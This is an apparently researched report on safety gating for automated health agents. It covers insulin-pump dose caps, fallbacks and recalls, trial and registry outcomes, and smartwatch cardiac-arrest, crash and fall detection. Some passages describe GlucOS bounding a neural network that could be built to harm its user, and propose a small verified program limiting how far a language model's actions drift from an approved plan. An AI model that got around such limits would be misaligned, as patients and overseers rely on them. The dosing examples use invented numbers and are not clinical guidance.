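Small risks also add up over repeated actions. Bengio and colleagues calculate that if each of 25 actions has a 10% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm is 93%. An agent that adjusts a dose every five minutes makes 288 decisions a day. If each had an independent 0.1% chance of causing harm, the chance of at least one harm in a day would be about 25%. A gate for such an agent needs a limit for the whole day as well as one for each dose.

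### Unknown error rates and actions that can be undone

The collapse example assumed known error rates, but a developer has to estimate them. Showing with 95% confidence that a false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 independent windows without a false alarm. Sensitivity is harder to measure because real collapses are rare. If a detector caught 21 of 30 collapses, its true sensitivity could be anywhere from about 52% to 83%.

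The developer can vary each uncertain number and see whether the decision changes. If the watch is being worn, the probability of a collapse after an unanswered alert stays between about 9% and 14% across the plausible range of sensitivity, so the agent should call regardless. But if more than about 6% of windows come from a watch off the wrist, the agent should not call. Measuring how often people take off their watches would therefore improve this decision more than testing the detector on another 30 collapses.

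Error rates can also change after release. *Drift-to-Action Controllers* (2026) describes a running upper bound on the error among the cases a system accepts. An agent could become more cautious as that bound rises. But calculating the bound requires someone to supply correct answers for recent cases, and the agent's own log contains few of them. *Agents' Last Doubt* (2026) points out that records of past actions don't show what would have happened under another choice. If an agent stays silent during a collapse that nobody reports, its log looks the same as on an ordinary day.

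When an agent's error rates are uncertain, it can start with an action that is easy to undo. It can sound an alarm on the watch and then ring a neighbour, with a countdown that lets the user cancel the call. Each step reduces the harm from a mistake and may bring new evidence. Other actions can't be undone. Stopping an insulin pump, for example, doesn't remove the insulin it has already delivered. Waiting can also cause irreversible harm if the person needs help during the countdown.

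### The harm that caution does

Any gate designed as if abstaining did no harm protects people from false actions at the expense of those who need help. Suppose the collapse detector also required a second sensor to agree before it called, and that this sensor confirmed 80% of real collapses and removed 90% of the remaining false alarms. Among 10 million wearers, needless calls would fall from about 500 a day to 50, but the agent would miss about 14 more collapses a day. If a missed collapse is 100 times as bad as a needless call, those misses do as much harm as about 1,370 needless calls, while the check prevents only 450. The extra check would make the agent worse, even though a much larger share of its calls would be for real collapses.

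Delay also does harm. If waiting for a reply does a tenth of the harm of missing the collapse altogether, the probability of collapse above which the agent should call without asking first falls from 29% to about 7%. A probability of 0.7% still justifies asking first, but a high-risk wearer would have a stronger reason to want an immediate call.

For some conditions, suppressing an uncertain alert does little harm. Sološenko and colleagues recommend it for atrial fibrillation screening. If an irregular rhythm lasts for hours, the watch has many more chances to detect it. Suppressing an alert about a collapse is riskier because the person may not get another chance at help. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) acknowledges that when abstaining is itself risky, the threshold needs a separate analysis, and that agents need a conservative default action. For a collapse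 detector, that default could be calling a neighbour.

### Evidence for each level of action

The table below lists proposed evidence requirements for the five levels of action. They are inferred from the theory and studies above and need testing.

| Level | Evidence to require | What to do without it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Record | No proof of accuracy, but the time, device, software version and quality result | Record a gap, never an invented value |
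| 2. Inform | A passed quality check and a known error range | Mark the value as doubtful or ask for a repeat |
| 3. Advise | Several readings from the same device and software version, and advice that stays the same across the error range | Ask for a measurement with a better device |
| 4. Contact someone | A probability above the cost threshold, calculated with shared failures, and an unanswered question unless delay is too dangerous | Keep trying to reach the user, then alert a contact the user chose for doubtful cases |
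| 5. Change a treatment or device | A recent reading, an independent check of the sensor, and an acceptable risk of harm even if a plausible fault is present | Switch to a fallback that the user and their doctor agreed on in advance |

The level sets only the minimum requirements. Advice to stop taking a heart medicine, for example, should meet the requirements for level five. Within level four, texting a relative can have a lower threshold than calling an ambulance, if the relative can help.

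Level five needs a compromise, because nobody will prick a finger before each of 288 daily dose decisions. One independent check could remain valid for a limited time, such as a day, and a cap on the dose would limit the harm if the sensor failed before the next check. A developer could test different validity periods by replaying recorded glucose data with added sensor faults, then counting the harmful doses that the gate let through and the necessary doses that it blocked.

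## Automated insulin delivery as a working case

Automated insulin delivery (AID) systems adjust insulin doses up to 288 times a day using readings from one glucose sensor, so they need to limit the harm a wrong reading can cause. Trials, patient registries and recalls provide evidence on how well these limits work.

### One control cycle

An insulin pump delivers rapid-acting insulin in two ways. A slow background supply, called basal insulin, covers the glucose the body releases between meals, and larger doses cover food. In most current systems, the user still enters each meal and the program adjusts the rest.

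Insulet's *Safety constraints for a control algorithm based drug delivery system* is a patent from the maker of the Omnipod pump. It explains how protections can work, but a patent does not show what a product does, and an Omnipod may follow different rules. The patent describes a cycle of about five minutes:

1. The CGM sends a reading.
2. The program forecasts glucose from recent readings and past insulin doses.
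3. It proposes a dose that would bring the forecast to a target.
4. Safety limits reduce the dose if it is too large.
5. The pump delivers what remains.
6. The next reading arrives, and the program starts again.

Here is a simplified cycle with invented numbers. A person needs 1 unit of background insulin an hour, or 0.083 units per cycle. Each extra unit eventually lowers their glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the target is 110. The sensor shows a steady 150, and 0.3 units of extra insulin from earlier doses have yet to act:

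forecast = 150 − 0.3 × 50 = 135 mg/dL

extra insulin needed = (135 − 110) ÷ 50 = 0.5 units

The program gives a quarter of this now, so it can adjust if the next reading is different. With the background insulin, the dose is 0.125 + 0.083, or about 0.21 units.

In the next cycle, the program counts the new 0.125 units as active. *GlucOS* (Venugopalan, Vijayanand and colleagues, 2024), a paper on a research AID system of the same name, notes that insulin can take up to six hours to absorb fully. If the program didn't count the active insulin, it would keep ordering the same correction until the first dose affected the readings.

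### A false low and a false high

Suppose the same person's true glucose is 110 mg/dL, which is on target, and the sensor is wrong by 60 for half an hour. If it reads 50, the pump stops all insulin. If it reads 170, the program calculates that the person needs 1.2 extra units and delivers a quarter of the remaining amount in each of six cycles, starting with 0.30 units and ending with 0.07.

| | Sensor reads 50 | Sensor reads 170 |
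|---|---|---|
| Error in the insulin delivered | 0.5 units too little | About 1 unit too much |
| Eventual glucose if nothing corrects the error | About 135 mg/dL | About 60 mg/dL |
| What the pump can do once the sensor recovers | Deliver the missing insulin | Withhold later background insulin |

The false low causes a small rise in glucose that the pump can correct. The false high is harder to fix because the pump can't remove insulin from the body. Withholding background insulin for an hour would bring the total dose back to what it should have been, but the extra unit acts first, so glucose would still dip and the person might need sugar.

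According to Venugopalan and colleagues, too much insulin can kill within hours and too little within days. That favours withholding insulin when a reading is doubtful, but only for a limited time, because pump users usually have no long-acting insulin in reserve. Four hours without insulin would raise this person's glucose by about 200 mg/dL, to 310, and ketones could start to build up.

### Limits on each dose and on active insulin

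Insulet's patent describes two caps that do not depend on the glucose reading. The first limits each cycle to six times the background amount, or 0.5 units for this person. The second limits the program to the background rate once the pump has delivered three times the background amount over the past three hours, or 9 units here.

Neither cap would have limited the doses given during the false high, because the largest single dose was about 0.38 units and the half-hour total was about 1.5 units. The caps have to be this loose because a person may need that much insulin after a meal they didn't enter. Six of the 9 units would be extra, enough to lower glucose by 300 mg/dL. The caps therefore keep a faulty program from dosing without limit, but they don't prevent overdoses caused by a moderate sensor error.

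In the example, the count of active insulin did more to limit the harm. The program stops adding insulin once the extra amount matches the apparent need:

largest excess = 60 ÷ 50 = 1.2 units

But if the sensor kept reading 60 mg/dL too high, the program would replace the extra insulin as it wore off and keep the person's actual glucose at about 50 mg/dL.

### Stopping insulin

The patent's program stops insulin whenever the sensor reads below a threshold such as 60 mg/dL, regardless of the forecast. GlucOS also stops background insulin when the forecast reaches its shut-off threshold. Acting on a predicted low gains time, because insulin already in the body keeps working after the pump stops. But a false fall in the readings can then stop insulin before the displayed value is low.

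The patent also covers recovery from a low. Eating sugar to treat a low can make glucose rise steeply, and a program that gave insulin in response could cause another low. If glucose climbs from below 70 mg/dL by more than 2 mg/dL a minute, the program can limit delivery to the background rate for a period such as 25 minutes. The same rule could help with the rebound after a false low caused by pressure on the sensor.

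A false low reading that lasts a long time needs a different protection. The patent's program keeps a running total of the background insulin it has withheld, with older amounts counting for less. When the total exceeds three hours' worth, the pump returns to its background rate and asks the user to acknowledge this or enter a new calibration value. Glucose would normally rise in someone who has had no insulin for over three hours, so a reading that stays low may be wrong. But if the low is real, perhaps after long exercise, restarting insulin makes it worse.

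### Missing readings and the preset rate

When readings stop arriving, the patent's program relies on its last forecasts for three cycles, about 15 minutes. What happens next depends on the last reading and on how often the forecasts called for a stop. With a target of 110 mg/dL, the rules would be:

| Last reading (mg/dL) | When to stop insulin | Length of stop before the preset rate resumes |
|---|---|---|
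| Above 100 | All three forecasts called for it | 20 minutes |
| Above 70, up to 100 | At least two called for it | 20 minutes |
| Above 60, up to 70 | Any called for it | 45 minutes |
| 60 or below | Always, without waiting for three cycles | 60 minutes |

If the condition for a stop isn't met, the pump switches directly to the preset background rate. This is roughly what an ordinary pump would deliver, without any correction for high or low glucose. The fallback is reasonable when the program has no current readings, because a permanent stop would eventually cause harm and the last automatic dose may no longer be appropriate. The program alerts the user to the missing readings after an hour.

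GlucOS uses a stricter time limit. When a reading is missing, it switches from its neural network to a simpler program, which fills in gaps of up to about 30 minutes. After that, the user takes over the dosing. This works well for someone who is awake and knows what to do, but poorly for a sleeping child.

Such gaps are common enough to matter. Over eleven months, GlucOS completed 96.5% of its cycles for its one insulin user, so about ten a day failed. The most common source of failure was communication with the pump.

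### Finger-sticks and alarms

A finger-stick test is the main protection against a steady sensor bias, because the caps and timers don't detect readings that are plausible but wrong. A program can request a test when its own behaviour is unusual. According to a recall text republished by Beudamed, the Omnipod system warns users to check their blood glucose if automatic dosing reaches its maximum while glucose readings stay high. The blood test helps show whether the sensor is reading too high or the insulin isn't working as expected.

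The software must then use the result correctly. MiniMed's *URGENT MEDICAL DEVICE CORRECTION* (2026) warns that some 780G pumps might not respond correctly to a manually entered blood value when the sensor value is beyond limits, which is when a blood test is especially useful.

Alarms can also fail. The FDA warned that phone settings, updates and new hardware can silence alerts from glucose sensors and AID systems. The American Hospital Association (2025) reports that some of these missed alerts may have contributed to severe low blood sugar, ketoacidosis and death. A developer can't assume the user heard an alarm just because the software sent it, which is another reason to ask the user for a reply.

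### How GlucOS limits a dosing program

Neural networks may be better than current programs at anticipating meals, but how they arrive at a dose is hard to inspect. Venugopalan and colleagues built GlucOS to limit the damage a bad network could do, even one designed to harm the user.

Each new reading goes to two programs. The neural network proposes a dose based on what it expects to happen. A simple controller, called the reactive safe model, calculates a dose from measured glucose and past insulin only. GlucOS then limits how far ahead the network may get:

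network's insulin − safe model's insulin ≤ 3 hours of background insulin

The difference covers the past three hours, so for a person who needs 1 unit an hour, the network can give up to 3 units early. If the expected meal never comes, the body's glucose production should use up the extra insulin over the next three hours. Venugopalan and colleagues acknowledge that a wrong prediction could still cause low blood glucose.

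They tested the limit on 21 simulated people, using a network that ordered ten times the right dose. The measure was time in range, the share of time with glucose between 70 and 180 mg/dL:

| Dosing program | Average time in range |
|---|---|
| Good network, no limit | 88.44% |
| Good network, limited | 86.84% |
| Safe model alone | 82.48% |
| Tenfold overdose, no limit | 0% |
| Tenfold overdose, limited | 78.22% |

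The limit lowered the good network's time in range by less than two percentage points and prevented a simulated disaster. Still, a time in range of 78.22% leaves glucose out of range about a fifth of the time. Venugopalan and colleagues don't report how much of that time, on average, was spent below 70, although their main safety goal was to keep time below 70 under 4%.

GlucOS also checks the commands that reach the pump. The driver, which is the software that controls the pump, might have a fault and send an order for 3 units twice. A small program compares each command with the original order and blocks any that don't match. In a test with a pump attached to a stuffed animal, the program caught every command that the researchers had added, dropped or changed.

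A third check compares the observed change in glucose with the change GlucOS calculates from past insulin. If glucose falls at least 30 mg/dL an hour faster than calculated, GlucOS stops insulin. If the mismatch lasts more than two hours, GlucOS alerts the user and hands over control.

All three protections depend on the CGM working. Venugopalan and colleagues exclude attacks that tamper with sensors or pump hardware, but they include an attacker who changes the sensor reading indirectly by serving food with a chosen amount of carbohydrate. The network and the safe model use the same reading, so if it is 60 mg/dL too high, both calculate too much insulin, and the difference between their outputs can stay small. A constant bias also barely affects the hourly change, so the third check could miss it too.

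### GlucOS in real use

Seven people used GlucOS, but only one, whom the paper calls Bob, received insulin from it. He spent 97.2% of his time in range during a week with the neural network, compared with 96.3% when the safe model controlled his pump. Ordinary differences between weeks could easily explain that gap. During the week with the network, the limit replaced the network's dose with the safe model's 27.1% of the time.

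Over a later 90-day period, the third check found a mismatch 9.0% of the time, or about two hours a day. The longest episode lasted 65 minutes, so GlucOS never had to hand over control. Bob and the researchers reviewed one week and attributed all five of that week's episodes lasting at least half an hour to exercise. So the check was detecting a real change in his body, but nobody has shown that it would also detect a faulty sensor.

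The other six users, all students, received only warnings of approaching lows. GlucOS predicted these lows by fitting a straight line to the past 20 minutes of readings and extending it by 15 minutes. Over two months, the students' average time below 70 mg/dL fell from 2.7% to 1.6%, or about 16 minutes less a day. All six improved, but there was no comparison group, so the improvement may have come simply from paying more attention to their glucose.

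One participant got no warnings after losing internet access on a canoe trip, because the warnings came from a separate app that read its data from a server. The team moved the warnings into the main program on the phone, where they now work offline. This made the program that has to be trustworthy slightly larger.

### Severe lows and ketoacidosis

*Hybrid closed-loop insulin therapy and risk of severe hypoglycaemia and diabetic ketoacidosis* (Karges, Rosenbauer and colleagues, 2025), the largest recent comparison, followed 13,922 people aged 2 to 20 at 250 diabetes centres, mostly in German-speaking countries. About half used AID, and the rest used a pump and a glucose sensor without automatic dosing. Ketoacidosis is a dangerous build-up of ketones. HbA1c is a blood test that reflects average glucose over recent months.

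| Events per 100 patient-years | AID | Pump and sensor without automation | Rate ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severe lows | 5.59 | 6.63 | 0.84 (0.69 to 1.03) |
| Coma from a low | 0.62 | 0.91 | 0.68 (0.48 to 0.97) |
| Ketoacidosis | 1.74 | 0.96 | 1.81 (1.37 to 2.40) |
| Ketoacidosis, HbA1c of 8.5% or more | 5.25 | 1.53 | 3.43 (1.69 to 6.97) |

AID users also spent 64% of their time in range, compared with 52% for the others, a gain of almost three hours a day. If automation caused all the differences in outcomes, it would prevent one coma for every 345 years of use and cause one extra case of ketoacidosis for every 128 years. But families and doctors chose the treatments, and although Karges and colleagues adjusted for known differences between the groups, some differences may remain.

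Randomised trials avoid that problem but have far fewer events. *Automated Insulin Delivery Systems and Glucose Management in Children and Adolescents* (Steiman de Visser, Waraich and colleagues, 2025) combined 11 trials with 901 participants. Time in range rose by 11.5 percentage points, but seven of the eight cases of ketoacidosis were in the AID groups. The paper's summary describes AID as improving glucose "without increasing adverse events", which does not fit its reported ratio of 2.24 for ketoacidosis.

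The 95% interval for that ratio, 1.13 to 4.42, looks too narrow. With seven events in one group and one in the other, the standard error of the ratio's logarithm is at least

√(1/7 + 1/1) ≈ 1.07

A 95% interval should then run from about one-eighth of the estimate to about eight times it. The trials are consistent with the registry's finding of more ketoacidosis but add little certainty.

Smaller analyses are also inconclusive. In children under seven, *Efficacy and safety of hybrid closed-loop systems in children* gives an odds ratio for ketoacidosis of 2.16, with an interval from 0.22 to 21.04. Other evidence suggests a lower risk. *Severe Diabetic Ketoacidosis in Children with Type 1 Diabetes* cites a study of 3,157 American users of Tandem's Control-IQ system that found lower rates of adverse events, including ketoacidosis. *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control* reports six hospital visits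 for high glucose or ketoacidosis in the year after a group started Omnipod 5, down from 15 the year before. However, people may start a new treatment after an unusually bad year and then improve anyway.

*Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review of trials, attributes ketoacidosis to failed infusion sets (the tube and needle that carry insulin into the body) or to people not using the device as intended, rather than to the dosing programs. But the comparison group in the registry also used pumps, so infusion set failures alone don't explain why AID users had more ketoacidosis. Perhaps some AID users notice a failure later because they expect the system to handle high glucose, or perhaps some skip more meal doses. The registry result doesn't show which explanation is right.

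### Faults on record

The largest recent incident involved a safety feature that stops insulin pumps when they detect a blockage. Some Tandem Mobi pumps raise a blockage alarm when nothing is blocked, then withhold insulin until the user acknowledges the alarm and restarts delivery. Newsroom America's *FDA* (2026) cites FDA figures of 1,248 serious injuries and no deaths associated with the fault by 28 October 2026. Someone who slept through the alarm for eight hours would have almost no active insulin left.

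The Mobi had a similar software fault in 2025. AI Analytics' *FDA recall Z-0427-2026* (2025) describes pumps that wrongly detected a failure of the vibration motor, which makes the pump buzz during alerts. The pump then stopped delivering insulin and ended the CGM session. Mugglehead reports four serious injuries and more than 17,700 affected pumps in the United States. A speaker problem could also stop insulin delivery in Tandem's t:slim X2, and ACP's *Diabetes devices recalled, generics approved* (2025) reports 700 adverse events and 59 injuries.

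Stopping a pump that can't sound an alarm may be justified, because a later overdose might go unnoticed, but stopping is also dangerous if the user doesn't respond. After a speaker failure, it might be less harmful for the pump to keep delivering insulin at a low background rate and alert the user's phone. A suspected blockage is harder to handle because the insulin may not get through, but the pump could retry with a small amount before suspending treatment. Both suggestions would need testing.

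Software faults have also affected the sensor data. An FDA record from March 2026 covers the iLet, an AID pump made by Beta Bionics. Two software versions could delay readings from a Dexcom G7 sensor and then switch to dosing without the CGM, even if the sensor was working. The pump still gave background insulin and the meal doses the user requested, but it corrected highs and reduced insulin for lows only if the user entered blood glucose values.

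In other cases the insulin doesn't reach the body. Express Scripts' *Medical Device Correction for Omnipod 5 Pods* reports 18 serious adverse events after a manufacturing fault left small tears in the internal tubing of some pods. The program can count leaked insulin as active and hold back the next correction, even though the sensor correctly shows high glucose. An AID system therefore needs to allow for errors in its delivery record as well as in its sensor readings.

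Few of these records trace a severe low to one wrong reading. Such events aren't necessarily rare, because investigators would often need a blood measurement from the same moment to identify them. *Hybrid closed-loop therapy in adults with type 1 diabetes in England* groups sensor failures, inaccuracies and skin reactions together, and this group accounted for 19 of 36 adverse events. In very young Omnipod 5 users, *Glycemic Outcomes Persist for up to 2 Years in Very Young Children* attributes 72.2% of device problems to the pod and 12.7% to the sensor or its transmitter.

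Incident counts also depend on how companies handle complaints, so a low count can mean a safe device or poor reporting. MedTech Dive reports that the FDA sent Beta Bionics a warning letter in January 2026 over its handling of complaints about severe low and high glucose.

### Mistakes by users

A wrong meal entry can do more damage than a moderate sensor error. Suppose the person in the example takes 1 unit for every 10 grams of carbohydrate. They enter 60 grams but eat only 20, so they get 4 units too many, enough to lower glucose by 200 mg/dL. The program can withhold only 1 unit of background insulin an hour, so it would need four hours to offset the mistake, and the person has to eat to make up the difference.

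If a user enters 20 grams of carbohydrate and eats 60, glucose rises and the program can gradually add the missing insulin. An agent that is unsure about a meal can therefore start with a smaller dose and add more later. This allows some high glucose in order to avoid a dangerous low.

In the study of very young children, one child had severe low blood sugar after getting a mealtime insulin dose without a meal and then vomiting. In *Looking Beyond Glycaemic Control*, seven adverse events came from choosing the wrong mode or giving a wrong dose, and two people stopped using Omnipod 5 because of safety concerns about user error.

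Poor software can make such mistakes easier. The FDA's *Class 2 Device Recall Omnipod 5 Automated Insulin Delivery System* (2025) describes a failure that occurred when users magnified a number field on an iPhone while typing a digit. On the iLet, active icons let people bypass the lock screen, and the FDA warned that someone could announce a meal without permission and cause severe low blood sugar. A dose entry that looks valid may not be what the user intended or may come from someone else.

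Wrong settings can cause harm for much longer than one bad meal entry. Insulet's patent guards against this by estimating the background rate from the insulin a person actually uses. It assigns half of the daily total to background needs, so for someone who uses 48 units a day:

48 × 0.5 ÷ 24 = 1 unit an hour

If the user had typed 10 units an hour instead of 1, a dose cap based on the typed value would also be ten times too high. Basing the cap on the estimate avoids this, though the estimate would take time to adapt if a person's needs changed suddenly.

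Venugopalan and colleagues found nine bugs in GlucOS when they used mathematical proofs to check its code. One could have caused a division by zero in the dose calculation if a user entered the same start and end time for a background insulin rate. The core dosing algorithms were correct, and the bugs were in parts that had seemed less critical, such as user settings.

User errors also make sensor faults harder to find. In *Detection of Bias Injection Attacks on the Glucose Sensor*, Tosun, Teixeira and colleagues use a mathematical model to show that an incorrectly entered meal size can look like a false sensor reading. An agent might resolve some of these cases by asking "Did you eat what you entered?" before concluding that the sensor is wrong.

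### What carries over to other agents

AID has advantages that other health agents often lack. Its task centres on one measured quantity, glucose, and its main tool, insulin, acts directly on it. ChatGPT had no such target when it graded a person's heart health from years of watch data, and no later reading could show that an F was wrong.

AID also has a usable model of the body. The effect of a unit of insulin varies, but doctors and users can estimate it for each person. Steiman de Visser and colleagues found that, in trials, AID increased time in range by 19.7 percentage points at night but only 8.5 during the day. Meals and exercise make glucose harder to predict during the day, so an agent may help less with a less predictable condition.

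New glucose readings arrive every five minutes, and many dosing errors show their effects within hours. An agent that adjusted blood-pressure tablets might wait weeks to see the full effect of a change, and would have far fewer chances to correct a mistake. But frequent readings don't correct a constant sensor bias.

The preset rate gives AID a fallback that still treats the patient. Developers of other agents should look for a similar fallback, such as keeping a patient on the last dose their doctor approved. Simply stopping may not be safe, as the Mobi injuries show. The fallback also needs a time limit and a way to reach someone who can take over.

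Time limits on old data and dose caps that don't depend on the sensor should be easy to adapt for other health agents. The GlucOS design could also limit a language model. The model would propose an action, and a small, well-tested program would track how far the model's choices had moved from an approved plan. For a coaching agent, that program could cap the running distance added in a month. The method is much harder to apply to an agent that decides whether someone with chest pain can wait until morning, because there is no dose to cap and a single wrong answer may be fatal.

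## Alarms and emergency calls from watches and home sensors

An insulin pump can give a small dose first and add more later, but a watch can't make a partial call to emergency services. Watches that make these calls therefore try to confirm a suspicious reading first, usually by asking the wearer. One of the best-documented examples is a feature on Google's Pixel Watch that calls for help when it can't find a pulse. The FDA (2025) cleared the feature for sale without a prescription, and it is off by default.

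The Pixel Watch 3's loss of pulse detection is for people whose hearts stop when nobody is there to notice. Shah and Sunshine (2025), in *Loss of Pulse Detection on the Google Pixel Watch 3*, report that in the Seattle area, 20% of people survive a cardiac arrest outside hospital if someone witnesses it, compared with 4% if nobody does. They put the share of arrests that nobody witnesses at between half and three-quarters. Radboudumc, a Dutch hospital developing a similar system, says in *Smartwatch reliably detects cardiac arrest* that 30% of people are alone when it happens. How many people a watch could help depends heavily on which figure is right.

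### From a missing pulse to a call

Shah and Sunshine, who work at Google, describe the steps, and Google's *Loss of Pulse Detection* (2025), the instructions for users, gives the timings:

1. The green light sensor registers a sudden, large drop in the pulsing part of its signal while the accelerometer shows that the arm is still.
2. A neural network uses data from both sensors to estimate the probability that the pulse has just stopped.
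3. The watch turns on extra lights and light detectors to look for a weak pulse. It also checks that it is on a wrist. These background checks can take up to 20 seconds.
4. The watch vibrates and asks whether the wearer is OK. A tap, an arm movement or a returning pulse ends the alarm. Otherwise, the question stays on the screen for 15 seconds.
5. A 20-second countdown begins, with a loud sound. Now only a tap can stop it.
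6. The watch or its paired phone calls emergency services. A recorded message says that the wearer has no detectable pulse and isn't responding, and the watch shares an approximate location.

The first step uses sensors that normally run anyway, so the feature needs little extra battery power. People near the wearer can't hear the recorded message, but anyone can press a button on the watch to speak to the operator.

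Asking the wearer before calling takes 35 seconds. Shah and Sunshine write that the chance of survival falls by 7% to 10% for every minute without resuscitation, so the delay lowers it by roughly 4% to 6% for someone in cardiac arrest. But asking also prevents many needless calls. According to the FDA summary, which Google's subsidiary Fitbit prepared, wearers cleared more than 98% of the prompts in everyday use, so without them the watch would call at least 50 times as often.

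Asking the wearer to respond does little when the watch is off the wrist, because taking it off can cause both the false alarm and the lack of a reply. Google warns that a false alert can occur when someone takes off the watch and it still senses a wrist. Sleeping on an arm can also trigger one by cutting off the blood supply to the wrist, and a sleeping person may be slow to notice the watch vibrate.

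The arm-movement rule could also cancel a real alarm. If a bystander shakes the wearer or starts chest compressions during the first 15 seconds, the watch might register the movement as a response. A bystander can call for help, though, so a person who is alone and whose arm jerks during the arrest would be in more danger.

### Testing with blocked circulation

Shah and Sunshine estimate that volunteers would have to wear watches for millions of years in total to capture hundreds of cardiac arrests. They instead had patients with implanted defibrillators wear a watch during a defibrillator test they were already due to have. In that test, doctors briefly put the heart into ventricular fibrillation, a rhythm that pumps no blood, and the defibrillator shocks it back to normal.

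The team then compared these recordings with recordings from people whose wrist circulation they had blocked with an inflatable tourniquet. The strength of the signal at normal pulse frequencies did not differ significantly between the two sets. That allowed Google to collect most of its data with tourniquets, which are safer and quicker. The training and development data included 99 people with blocked circulation and more than 100,000 hours of recordings from people going about their lives.

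In the main validation study, researchers blocked the circulation of 135 people, and the watch detected 69.3% of these staged events (95% interval 64.3% to 74.1%). After adjusting for a second study, of simulated collapses in 21 people, Fitbit estimated the sensitivity at 64.5% (55.7% to 74.2%). The feature misses about one staged event in three, and probably more when the person has just fallen, because it needs the arm to be still.

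The tourniquet imitates well the signal that the light sensor receives when blood stops reaching the wrist, but it imitates the rest of a cardiac arrest less well. The volunteer's heart keeps beating, so the volunteer doesn't gasp or convulse. The FDA summary lists hand and finger movements while the pulse is absent as a limiting factor. A tourniquet also stops the pulse abruptly, which suits an algorithm that first looks for a sudden drop.

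Many real arrests develop gradually. *First automated detection of a cardiac arrest using a commercially available smartwatch* (van den Beuken, Tuinman and colleagues, 2026) describes one in an 82-year-old man who was dying of a brain haemorrhage in intensive care. With his representative's consent, the researchers put a Samsung watch on his wrist after doctors had withdrawn life support. His heart rate and blood pressure fell over about three minutes. The researchers later ran their own algorithm, not Google's, on the recording. It detected the arrest when his average arterial pressure had fallen to 9 mmHg, too low to sustain him, although he still had a faint pulse of about 30 beats a minute.

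The case shows that a consumer watch can record a usable signal during an unstaged arrest. The watch raised no false alarms, but the man had worn it for less than an hour before he died, and he was sedated and still. van den Beuken and colleagues point out that a gradual decline makes it hard to decide when to raise an alarm. An algorithm loses time if it waits until flow stops completely, but it will raise more false alarms in living people with cold hands if it treats a weak pulse as an arrest. The first step of Google's algorithm might not respond to such a decline, though nobody ran the algorithm on this recording.

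Other research has similar limits. Radboudumc describes tests on patients during surgery, who lie still, and says testing in daily life is the next step. Until someone measures how often a watch detects real arrests at home, the best available estimate for Google's feature is 64.5%, which could be too high or too low.

### How often the watch calls by mistake

Three figures describe the calls:

| Evidence | Calls |
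|---|---|
| Validation study of 131 people | 1 false call in 7.75 years of wear |
| Two studies with hundreds of people | 1 false call in more than 21 years of wear |
| Everyday use | 1 call of any kind per 75 years of wear |

The first figure matches the specificity in the FDA summary, where the watch made no false call on 99.965% of days. One false call is too few to estimate the true rate precisely. The 95% interval of 99.804% to 99.999% corresponds to between one false call every 17 months and one in more than 250 years.

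The figure for everyday use is the most informative, but it includes any calls for real emergencies, and the summary doesn't say how many users it is based on. In *Loss of Pulse* (2026), an article from the Italian university UniSR, Sunshine says that the false-positive rate since launch is lower than in the earlier studies and that emergency services have not complained of excessive calls. He gives no numbers, and he helped develop the feature, so a count from the emergency services would be stronger evidence.

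At one call per wearer every 75 years, a million wearers would make about 13,300 calls a year, or 37 a day. The share for real arrests depends on how common arrests are among wearers. Shah and Sunshine describe unwitnessed arrests as rare. If we take that to mean roughly 100 a year per million wearers, the watch would detect about 65, or one for every 200 calls. With 500 arrests a year, about one call in 40 would be for a real arrest.

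Shah and Sunshine calculate the benefit from survival rates in the Seattle area, which are 20% for witnessed cardiac arrests and 4% for unwitnessed ones. At those rates, a watch would save one life for every six otherwise unwitnessed arrests if it detected all of them. At a sensitivity of 64.5%, it would save one life for about every ten.

It also assumes that a watch is as useful as a witness, which is optimistic because a watch can only call for help. A person in the room can also start chest compressions immediately and open the door for the ambulance crew. Witnessed cardiac arrests may also differ in other ways that make survival more likely.

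If the full benefit did apply, the alarms would save about 10 to 50 lives a year per million wearers in the two cases above, with about 260 to 1,300 calls for each life saved. That could still be worthwhile, because a trained operator answers first and some false calls will end when the wearer speaks. Its value depends on how many of the remaining calls divert an ambulance from someone else.

### Falls and car crashes

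*Smartwatch-based detection of loss of pulse* notes that several watches on sale detect falls and alert emergency services. A violent event, rather than a missing signal, triggers these features. A fall detector typically responds to a hard impact followed by stillness, and a crash detector to a much stronger deceleration. Both then check on the wearer and call emergency services if nobody answers, much as the Pixel Watch does.

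Falls are easier to stage than cardiac arrests, but staged falls can differ from those of frail people. Healthy volunteers who drop onto a mat hit it hard. A frail person may slide slowly from a chair, without any impact that a watch would detect, and lie on the floor for hours. A detector tuned on staged falls could therefore perform worst for frail people, who need it most.

False emergency calls can cluster, as they did with Apple's crash detection. Apple added the feature to phones and watches in September 2022, and that winter, dispatchers near American ski resorts received automatic calls from the devices of skiers who had fallen but weren't hurt. Roller coasters also set it off. Apple adjusted the feature in several software updates.

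A skier's tumble can resemble a crash, and a skier with a phone in a jacket pocket or a watch under a glove may not notice the prompt asking whether they need help. A developer who tested the prompt only in an office would badly overestimate how many false alarms it stops. A false alarm rate that looks tiny across all users nationally can also keep one small dispatch centre busy all weekend.

A drop in false calls after an update doesn't by itself show that the feature has improved. Raising the impact threshold would also reduce false calls, but it would make the feature miss more real crashes. Judging an update therefore requires the number of real crashes detected before and after it.

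### Fall sensors in the home

Radars, cameras, pressure mats and motion detectors can monitor for falls without any device on the body. They keep working while a watch is charging, and they suit people who forget to wear one or refuse to. But these systems have to use a speaker, rather than a vibration on the wrist, to check whether someone needs help, and a person who is hard of hearing may not answer. A visitor or a dog may also trigger the sensors.

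In an invented example, a sensor raises one false alert a week, and its owner has one real fall a year. The owner answers the spoken question after 95% of false alerts and 10% of real falls. Over a year, the 52 false alerts lead to 2.6 needless calls on average, and the real fall to 0.9 of a call. About one call in four is for a real fall, a rate most relatives would accept.

Suppose that ten of the 52 false alerts happen when the dog is alone in the flat. Nobody answers those alerts, so needless calls rise to about 12 a year and only one call in 14 is real. A better fall detector would help, and so would a cheap contact sensor on the front door, which could help the agent work out when the owner has gone out. The agent would have to avoid mistaking a visitor's departure for the owner's, since both open the door.

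### Alerts about an irregular rhythm

Most heart alerts notify the wearer of a possible problem without calling anyone, and the wearer decides what to do next. Atrial fibrillation is the main example, because it raises the risk of stroke and often causes no symptoms.

*Wearable Devices for Arrhythmia Detection* summarises the Apple Heart Study, one of the largest studies of these alerts. The study followed 419,297 people who had not reported having atrial fibrillation. Over a median of 117 days, 2,161 of them (0.52%) received an alert. The researchers offered them a remote consultation and an ECG patch to wear for up to a week, and 450 returned a patch with usable data.

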